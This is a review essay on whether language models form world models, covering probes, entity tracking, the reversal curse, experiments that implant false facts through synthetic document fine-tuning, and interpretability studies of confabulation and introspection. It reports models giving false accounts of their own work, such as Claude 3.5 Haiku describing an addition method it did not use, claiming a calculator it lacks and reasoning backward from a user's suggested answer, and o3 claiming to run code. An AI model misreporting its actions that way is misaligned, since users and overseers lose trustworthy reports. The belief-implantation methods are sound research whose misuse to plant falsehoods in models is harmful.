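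The probes failed when Barenholtz left whole continents out of their training data. Without the Americas, the median longitude error for Llama-2 was about 152 degrees. This test is much harsher than leaving out one country, because the probe has to extrapolate to longitudes outside its training data. The result shows that the probe's conversion into human coordinates doesn't extend across the globe, but it leaves open how the model itself arranges the continents. Barenholtz accepts that language models may contain world models, but argues that being able to read coordinates out of a model doesn't establish that it has one. He did not test any model larger than the smallest version of Llama-2.

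### Why word counts produce circles and timelines

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how associations between words can produce such orderly shapes. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and let P_i and P_j be their separate frequencies. The strength of their association is

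M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)],

which is positive if the words appear together more often than chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues found that for the months of the year, this number depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are. January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August.

In a 12 × 12 table of these associations, each row is then the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematically, the main patterns in such a table are always waves. Word-vector methods store the strongest patterns as coordinates, and the strongest pair of waves here goes through one cycle per year. Month number m therefore gets coordinates proportional to

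cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12).

The points for the twelve months form a circle on which December is next to January. Weaker, faster waves add ripples to the circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so their waves form an open, curved line, from which a linear probe can recover the date. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in both simple word vectors and large language models.

The months still formed a circle, in vectors of moderate length, even after every sentence mentioning two of them was deleted. Many other words also vary with the season, and a month's associations with those words are enough to determine its place in the circle.

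This explanation supports Barenholtz's warning, because simple counting produces geometry that looks like understanding. But it also weakens the contrast between word associations and a representation of the world. The counts follow a yearly cycle because the events people write about do, so a map that comes from associations can still be accurate. It is more useful to ask how precise the map is and whether the model uses it.

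### A timeline that bends around the present

Larger models seem to represent time unevenly. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 language models to rate how similar pairs of years are, for all years from 1525 to 2524. In most models, the formula that best predicted the ratings measured each year's distance from a reference year R on a logarithmic scale. For two years i and j on the same side of R, the predicted difference is

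d = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||.

If R is 2025, the ten years from 2005 to 2015 span log 20 − log 10, or log 2, on the logarithmic scale, the same distance as the 200 years from 1625 to 1825 (log 400 − log 200).

Li and colleagues set the reference year R to 2025 instead of fitting it. A separate estimate from the ratings gave 2010 for the largest Llama model, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2024 for GPT-4o, so the evidence is better for a reference point in the recent past than for any exact year. Li and colleagues also found a similar curve inside the models. In several of them, especially the larger ones, neurons that respond more to years than to plain numbers were least active near the reference year.

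The result shows a distortion in how models judge the similarity of years, which need not make them date events incorrectly. A historian might also call 1625 and 1825 similar for some purposes without being wrong about the dates. Li and colleagues also found an uneven timeline in separate text-embedding models, and suggest that it comes from the training text.

Longitude is a loop, so 179° east and 179° west are neighbours, but a linear probe places them at opposite ends of a scale. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports signs that a model may encode longitude as a loop. In that case, some of the apparent distortion in the map would come from the probe.

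### Evidence that models use spatial information

Interventions tell us more about whether a model uses a representation, and researchers have tried them on scenes described in the input. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identified a three-dimensional space in a model's activity and pushed the activity along directions in that space, for example towards "right". The push had the intended effect in 74.3% of cases across relations such as "left of" and "above". But the researchers applied it at the final token, just before the model produces its answer, so it may have made the word "right" more probable without changing any internal representation of where the object is.

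*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also changed models' answers by replacing activity in the middle layers. But its probes predicted spatial quantities with an R² of at most about 0.4, and the models used largely different features for different spatial tasks. The paper concludes that the representations are fragmented and only weakly connected to the models' decisions. Such representations resemble the local world models that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expected in general-purpose systems.

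### Markers of true and false statements

A general internal marker of truth would matter more than a map because a model could use it to check its own statements. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that language models' representations of true and false statements have a linear structure. If so, a probe could distinguish true statements from false ones by measuring activity along one direction.

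The evidence that such probes detect truth in general is weak. Barenholtz points to later studies, including *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2024), which found that truth probes fail to generalise in basic ways.

A probe could succeed by detecting word associations instead of truth. The words in the true sentence "Paris is in France" occur together more often than those in the false sentence "Paris is in Japan", so a probe trained on such pairs might only measure how familiar the combination is. It would then misjudge "Paris is not in Japan", which is true but contains nearly the same words as the false sentence. Barenholtz did not run his word-vector comparison on truth probes, so it is still unclear how much of their success comes from word associations.

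### Keeping track of objects in a story

A reader can't work out from fixed associations alone where a particular key is after somebody has moved it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tests this kind of tracking with short stories about tidying a room. In one, Anna puts a postcard into a box, moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts it into the box. The question is where one of the objects is now. The hardest stories have four objects and four containers.

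The researchers recruited 48 people and tested models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. People answered either in their own words or by choosing between two options. For the two-option format, the researchers checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a continuation with the object in the right place than to one with it in the wrong place.

People were right 75.3% of the time when answering in their own words and 79.3% when choosing an answer. When they used their own words, their accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the hardest ones they received. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. Among the Pythia models, accuracy on the choice task rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely above chance, to 89.6% at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron report human-level accuracy from 410 million parameters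 upward. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) made almost no errors in either format.

Training models to follow instructions raised their accuracy in the open format by up to 52 percentage points but did not improve it on the choice task. Apparently the smaller models could already track objects but couldn't express the result as an answer.

Drożdż and Heilbron also replaced the objects with invented words such as "pothlard", or with improbable things such as a volcano. Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. This is good evidence against simple word association, because a model can't have learned from its training text that a pothlard belongs in a drawer.

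The comparison with people is less reliable. The human averages leave out participants who scored below 50% on a task, which reduced the groups to 41 and 43. People also had at most 40 seconds to read and 15 to answer, while a language model can draw on the whole text when it answers. In several of the published examples of the choice task, the wrong continuation takes the object from a container that the story never mentioned, so a model could choose correctly by favouring words that have already appeared. In other examples, the wrong continuation uses the object's previous container, which rules out this shortcut.

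Earlier results were much worse. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster (2023) gave models lists of numbered boxes, their contents and a series of moves. Models trained only on text failed to track the contents, even with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, which had extra training on code, was the first to succeed. Kim, Schuster and a colleague later found that open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters could also do it, but only after heavy training on code.

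Drożdż and Heilbron attribute the difference to the artificial format of the box task. A more basic difference is also present in the questions. Kim and Schuster asked what a box contains, which requires combining every move into and out of it, while the questions about the stories ask for the location of one object. In the published examples, the last sentence that moves the object gives the answer, so a model could do well by finding that sentence, without keeping a record of the whole room.

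Drożdż and Heilbron did not examine the models' internal activity, so their results don't show which method the models use. They also tested only changes of location in very short texts. The training data for Pythia and OLMo 2, the other family of small models, included some code, so the study doesn't show that tracking develops from ordinary prose alone.

### Predicting what happens next

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, used language models to simulate an environment. The model reads the actions and responses so far, along with a new action, such as opening a drawer. It then predicts the environment's next response and whether the task is complete. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the real environment exactly.

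They used five text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). They tested existing models with and without three examples in the prompt, and also fine-tuned small ones on tens of thousands of recorded episodes. The share of correct predictions, in percent, was:

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | GPT-5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
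|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 67.1 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 49.4 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 44.3 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

The scores without fine-tuning are low partly because a model can predict the right state but describe it differently. Three examples nearly tripled Claude's score on TextWorld, and a model can learn the format from so few examples but hardly the rules of a whole environment. The fine-tuned scores, like the Othello results, show what a network can learn from records of one domain, but are little evidence of what it already knew from ordinary text.

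Small errors can also add up. If errors were independent, the fine-tuned model would predict all 30 steps of a household task correctly about 96% of the time, but all ten steps of a shopping trip only about 10% of the time. Many mismatches are harmless, though, so Li and colleagues also tested whole episodes. They had an agent act inside the simulated environment, replayed its actions in the real one, and divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's normal success rate in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means that actions chosen in the simulation succeeded as often as actions chosen in the real environment.

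With the fine-tuned Qwen model as the simulator, the average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but 0.67 in WebShop. The simulator can't predict what a real shop's search would return, so it generates fictional results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1, so the main problem was missing information about the shop.

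The ratio compares success rates, so it can hide errors about the state. In TextWorld, the weaker agent GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every simulated game but in only 69% of the replays. In SciWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded less often in simulation (46%) than in replays (58%). The simulator had learned from episodes played by GPT-4o, and weaker agents tend to take actions that are rare in those episodes. Training a simulator on the behaviour of four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio in SciWorld from 0.49 to 0.81.

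Even an imperfect simulator can help an agent avoid mistakes it can't undo. In WebShop, an episode ends as soon as the agent checks out. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two such checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but with up to 50 it rose only to 25.6%. Li and colleagues think repeated checks change the text the agent works from, and therefore its behaviour, which makes the simulator's predictions less accurate.

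## Experiments that teach a model new facts

Researchers who study a finished language model can rarely tell which text taught it a particular fact. They have more control when they train the model on a new fact themselves and check which other answers change. If the model has a connected picture of the world, a new fact should change its answers about everything that depends on that fact. For example, a person who hears that the only bridge to a village has closed also expects late post and empty guesthouses there, without reading about either. If the model instead stores facts as separate strings of words, its answers should change only for questions that resemble the training sentences.

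These experiments usually use fine-tuning, and researchers want to measure how it changes the model. That change made fine-tuning a doubtful way to find out what the orbit network had already learned.

### The reversal curse

The simplest consequence of "A is B" is "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether models pick it up. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each. Some statements always put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of..."), and others always put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains, the pairing of names and descriptions was random, so earlier training couldn't supply the answers. The largest GPT-3 model gave the following share of correct answers:

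| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% figure is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. On reversed questions, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Using larger models, training on more data and adding other celebrities described in both orders didn't help.

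Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. They then gave it the parent from each of the 1,573 parent-child pairs it had got right and asked for the child. GPT-4 named the child for only 33% of pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals. But Llama base models, which had no such training, showed a similar gap.

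GPT-4 easily reverses a statement given in its prompt. The model can evidently make the inference, but it doesn't do so while being trained on the statement.

Later work found that the problem depends on how developers train a model. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, reached about 80% on the name-to-description version of the test, where Llama scored 0%. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions. They argue that more text alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens. Their method gives the model the missing direction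 during training, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model has learned to infer it.

### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) found evidence that a model can connect separate facts, although the reversal curse makes its facts look isolated. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and a place with an uninformative label, such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no document said so. One example put it 16,900 km from Sydney. That distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, a second distance from another known city leaves at most two points, and a third usually decides between them.

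After training, the models could often identify the city, its country and a common food there, even though the questions contained no distances and the models wrote out no reasoning. They did better than a baseline that measured how often the same answers came up for the wrong labels. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the models couldn't simply copy the answers from a nearby known city. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't match memorised figures. For distant cities left out of the training data, the models' distance estimates were off by 283 km on average, and their estimates for nearby cities were less accurate.

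Other versions of the experiment used coins and mathematical functions. Models trained only on individual coin flips could tell whether a coin was biased. Models trained on single results of an unnamed function, such as 6 for an input of 19, could often write the function as code (divide by three and round down) and compute its inverse. However, the models failed to learn some functions, and Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models. The five hidden places were also easy to identify because all were the centres of famous cities. A model only had to find which city it already knew fit the distances, although this training did change its answers to questions about food, which the training data never mentioned.

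GPT-3.5 did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, and didn't let it reason in writing. It essentially failed on the cities and the coins. The reversal curse is the opposite result, since models can reverse a fact given in the prompt but not one learned in training. The two results are compatible if training on a label mainly changes what the network computes when it reads that label. "What is a common food in City 50337?" contains the label, so the training helps the model answer it. The reversed question, which numbered city is Paris, would probably be much harder. This can't be the full explanation, because the models also learned a mixture of two functions that had no label.

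### Implanting a false belief

A false fact is a harder test than a hidden true one, because it conflicts with what the model has already learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They sorted the facts by plausibility:

| Type of false fact | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
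| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The study compared three methods. The simplest was a persuasive system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, chosen as the best of 20. AlphaEdit, a "mechanistic" method, changes the network's weights. To teach a model that the capital of France is Rome, it uses the network's activity at the end of the subject, "France", as a key, and edits the weights so that this key retrieves "Rome" instead of "Paris".

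The third method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which Anthropic researchers had described earlier in 2025. A language model first writes several paragraphs about a world where the false fact is true, with supporting evidence and consequences. It then writes news articles, textbook passages and academic papers set in that world. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on 40,000 such documents, about 20 million tokens in all, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

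"Belief" here means that an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. Slocum and colleagues measured how far this was true by checking whether the model uses the fact in other tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles its activity for true statements. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

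### Indirect questions

One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In the indirect tests, the model had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Models trained on synthetic documents usually gave answers consistent with the false facts, except for some egregious ones. Prompted models did so too. The effect also appeared in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

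AlphaEdit largely failed, often implanting one aspect of a fact without its consequences. Adding more rewrites of each claim didn't reliably help. The test put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because Slocum and colleagues had to break detailed stories into single sentences, and long phrases make the "key" that AlphaEdit looks up less distinct. But the failure also suggests that a model's answers about related matters don't all depend on one stored link that an editing method can change.

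In one test, a model trained on documents about an invented theory of financial markets, "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring", had to improve a trading program. It built the theory into its plan and cited research by Dr Elena Marconi, a fictional researcher named in the description used to write those documents. The description also says that trading firms use the theory, so the model may have recalled the connection instead of working it out.

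In the same tests, with the number of documents fixed at 40,000, training on paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for indirect ones. Slocum and colleagues conclude that variety forces the model to integrate the fact into its existing knowledge. But varied documents also spell out more of the fact's consequences, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Treutlein and colleagues' hidden city experiment is clearer evidence of inference, because its training data contained only distances and directions.

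### Beliefs under challenge

The prompted models abandoned the false facts when challenged, while most of the beliefs implanted through documents persisted. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced the implanted beliefs. In another, a second language model argued against the false fact for four turns. The fine-tuned model often argued back, citing supporting details from its training documents.

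Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and gave it up to about 1,200 tokens for critical reasoning. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. On the cake question, its reasoning included the fact that 350°F is common advice, but it still chose 450°F. Extra reasoning might help a model that had learned to question its own premises, but current training may not reward such questioning.

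The internal measurements are harder to interpret. Standard truth probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the original facts as false. The probes did the same for prompted models, which abandoned the falsehoods as soon as someone objected, so a "true" classification doesn't show that a belief will last.

For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, including implanted ones. When tested on facts left out of their training, the probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all of the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. Even a successful probe may not have detected disbelief, because the synthetic documents contain unusually many words that express surprise, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe picked up traces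 of this style.

### Facts that did not take

The training failed mainly on blatantly false claims. The model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the mistakes in a text that stated it.

How well a model learned a fact depended on the probability it assigned to that fact before training. Slocum and colleagues measured this probability with multiple-choice questions, and it accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in success on most tests. Most beliefs appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but egregiously false ones needed more.

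How reliable the source seemed hardly mattered. Removing all named experts and institutions from the documents made no clear difference. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened only the egregious beliefs, as did a longer notice that listed the false parts. The original model could recognise such documents as false when asked, yet training on them still changed its answers. Only training data written as conversations with an instruction to pretend fully prevented the beliefs from carrying over to normal use.

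That result may reflect role-play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers can't assume a model believes an implanted fact, because the model may be playing a part or may treat the fact as true only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against simple pretence. A model told to pretend did well on direct questions but dropped the falsehood under scrutiny, unlike most of the fine-tuned models. However, the gravity model's behaviour clearly depended on context.

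### One model for thousands of false facts

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model that accepts any fact placed in a marked field of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in that field before each document. They then tested the model on facts it had never seen. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source.

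On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The low starting figure makes the change look larger than it was, because part of what the model learned was to stop saying where the fact came from. In a smaller trial, the original model went along with the fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without naming the source.

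These beliefs also gave way more often than those from separate training runs when a user objected twice. Extra training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt made them firmer, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it also optimised the behaviour they were measuring. They therefore translated the activity of the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were frequent when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they were no more frequent for false facts than for true ones.

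### Does a deep belief need a coherent world model?

A model may apply an implanted fact to software, budgets and safety rules because its training documents described many of those applications, not because it has a coherent world model. A better test would leave the consequences out of the documents. In an example from *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a model trained on the discovery of a new planet might also expect astronomy textbooks to change. Evidence on opinions suggests that such effects weaken as questions move further from the training topics. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations showed a smaller political shift on more distant topics, although the training still affected their results on a separate test of gender bias.

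Egregious facts are harder to teach, which could be a sign of coherence, since an inverse cube law conflicts with much else that a model has learned about physics. But the correct law also appears in far more training text than a golfer's career decisions do, so a model that only reflected how often claims appeared in its training text would show the same resistance. Both explanations fit the finding that egregious facts need more documents. The failed disclaimers favour the second explanation, because a model that took the reliability of sources into account should have discounted documents labelled as false.

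Training a model on one false fact can also change its answers to unrelated questions. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the "Ondari River". Models trained on documents about a single false fact, such as an oven temperature, lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, while the model trained on many facts kept most of it.

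A model's picture of the world could be well connected and still be wrong, because it comes from whatever text the model learned from. The hidden city experiment is good evidence for some of these connections, and the reversal curse shows that others are missing. But implanting a belief, even one that survives an argument, mostly shows how closely the picture follows the training text. The gravity experiment shows that a model can absorb a new law without making its other answers consistent with it.

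## How confabulation arises inside a model

Some experiments implant facts in a model and then examine its answers. Researchers can also trace what happens inside an unmodified model when it gets a question it can't answer. The statistics of training text explain why a network that only predicts text would guess, but developers usually train chat models further to decline such questions. A chat model may still decline a question about one person and invent an answer about another, so its internal activity must differ between the two cases.

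### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for this difference in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the names in between.

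They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. If x is the activity at one token, then

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b.

Each d is a fixed pattern, each a measures how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Nearly all the a's are zero on any one input. Researchers call the patterns features, because many of them respond to something a person can name. They intervene by adding a multiple of one pattern to x.

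Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. The features that scored best across all four types of name were in the middle layers. One feature responds to known names, such as "Michael Jordan". Another responds to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to two nonexistent works, the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

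These features were found in the base model, but they also affect whether the chat model declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every time, and when they removed that feature from its weights, it declined much less often than usual. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it normally declined to answer questions about. Training the chat model to decline seems to have used a signal already present in the base model.

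Adding the patterns shows that the features can control whether the model declines. But the added patterns were about twice as large as the model's entire normal activity at those layers, so the result is only weak evidence of how much the features control this at normal strength. Removing the pattern from the weights is better evidence, because it doesn't involve an exaggerated value.

The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. When the model answers a question about a person, later parts of the network copy facts from the person's name to the point where the answer begins. These parts copy less from unknown names, and when Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, they copied less even from a known name. The researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B, but the interventions had weaker effects there and in the larger Gemma model.

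### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable substitute for the model out of 30 million features, which let them graph which features strengthen or weaken which others for a given prompt. Because such a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, they tested it by changing the same features in that model.

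The first example is Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. When Haiku continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produces "pickleball". When a user asks which sport he plays, it responds with an apology for not finding a record of him. The graph shows that a group of "can't answer" features produces the apology. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group more strongly.

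A question about Michael Jordan's sport activates features that represent known names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

This arrangement fails when a name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. His name had activated several of the known-name and known-answer features, though less strongly than Jordan's had. These features weakened the "can't answer" features enough for the model to start an answer. The answer then had to include a title, and a famous deep-learning paper is a plausible guess for a deep-learning researcher. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, Haiku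 replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

Lindsey and colleagues could switch the behaviour in both directions:

| Question about | Normal answer | Change to the "known" features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthened | Names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weakened | Sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
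| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper by other people | Weakened | Declines, once the change is large enough |

Fisher's definition of bullshit depends on whether a system checks whether its statements are true. In these examples, Haiku mostly checks whether the name is familiar, which is a poor substitute for checking the answer. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows.

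In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that responds to text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its activity just before an answer helps predict whether the answer will be wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers excluded questions the model declined, so the model answered every question in this test, even when the feature was active.

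Some of the interventions on Haiku didn't work as the graph predicted. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Their method also gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Because they chose to publish successful cases, the Karpathy example shows that a confabulation can arise this way, but not that most do. Ferrando and colleagues found familiarity features in other companies' models too, so these features seem to be a common design, but the evidence that models decline to answer by default comes only from Haiku.

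### False accounts of the model's own work

A model can also confabulate about itself. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two processes in parallel. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other computes only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Haiku describes the method taught in school, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

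When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same two processes, with no sign of the method Haiku described. They explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It acquired its method as training adjusted its weights towards right answers, and its explanation by imitating the explanations people write. Haiku's account correctly describes how to add, so a user would have no reason to doubt it.

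Written reasoning that precedes an answer can be just as misleading. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The researchers call this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, though they can't rule out a computation that their method misses.

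In another version, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so Haiku divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other final answers, Haiku produced reasoning that led to those instead. On an easier problem that involved the square root of 0.64, Haiku did compute the root, and a wrong suggestion didn't change its result. Written reasoning can therefore be accurate or invented, and readers can't tell which from its style.

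Larger models make similar claims about their actions. In April 2025 Transluce, a research organisation, reported that OpenAI's o3 had claimed to run code that it had no means of running. Researchers outside OpenAI can't inspect o3's internal activity, so they can't tell whether this claim came from the same kind of guessing as Haiku's imaginary calculator.

### Asking a model about an injected thought

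These failures don't rule out that a model can sometimes report its internal states correctly. This is difficult to test because researchers usually don't know what those states are. Lindsey (2026) solved this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by putting a known state into the model.

He required four things of a genuine self-report:

- It is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes. A model may say that it is a transformer only because developers trained it to say so, which is accurate but fails this condition.
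- The model doesn't work it out by reading its own earlier output.
- The model internally registers that it is in the state before it reports it. A sudden tendency to say "love" in reply to "What are you thinking about?" wouldn't be enough.

For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern for the concept. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it noticed anything. He counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the concept correctly.

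At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Anthropic's released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though a true false-alarm rate of 2% would still give that result about one time in eight. Some versions trained to avoid refusing requests raised many false alarms. Base models did no better than chance after Lindsey subtracted their false alarms. Training after the base-model stage therefore seems to matter a great deal.

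Lindsey tested whether the injection simply made the model more likely to say yes, and found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because doing so let it mention the injected concept. He therefore told it to name any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

Most trials failed. In one of the odder failures, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. The model did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. The injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies seemed to reflect awareness of the concept. Even successful replies often included details Lindsey couldn't verify, such as how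 the thought felt, and the model may have made these up.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked about it. Opus 4.1 normally answered that the word was an accident. But when he added the pattern for bread to the model's activity from before that word, it answered that the word was intended. The model evidently uses its earlier activity to judge whether it meant to say something. But Lindsey had written the word himself, so a self-report can depend on internal activity and still be false.

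### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model raised a false alarm, in 30 and 50 trials. Detection was common at the best layers, but correct identification was much rarer:

| Model | Reports an injection (best layer) | Names the right concept (best layer) |
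|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Lindsey's 20% includes only replies that identify the right concept, so it should be compared with the last column. The rates for Qwen and Llama also leave out incoherent replies, which strong injections often cause.

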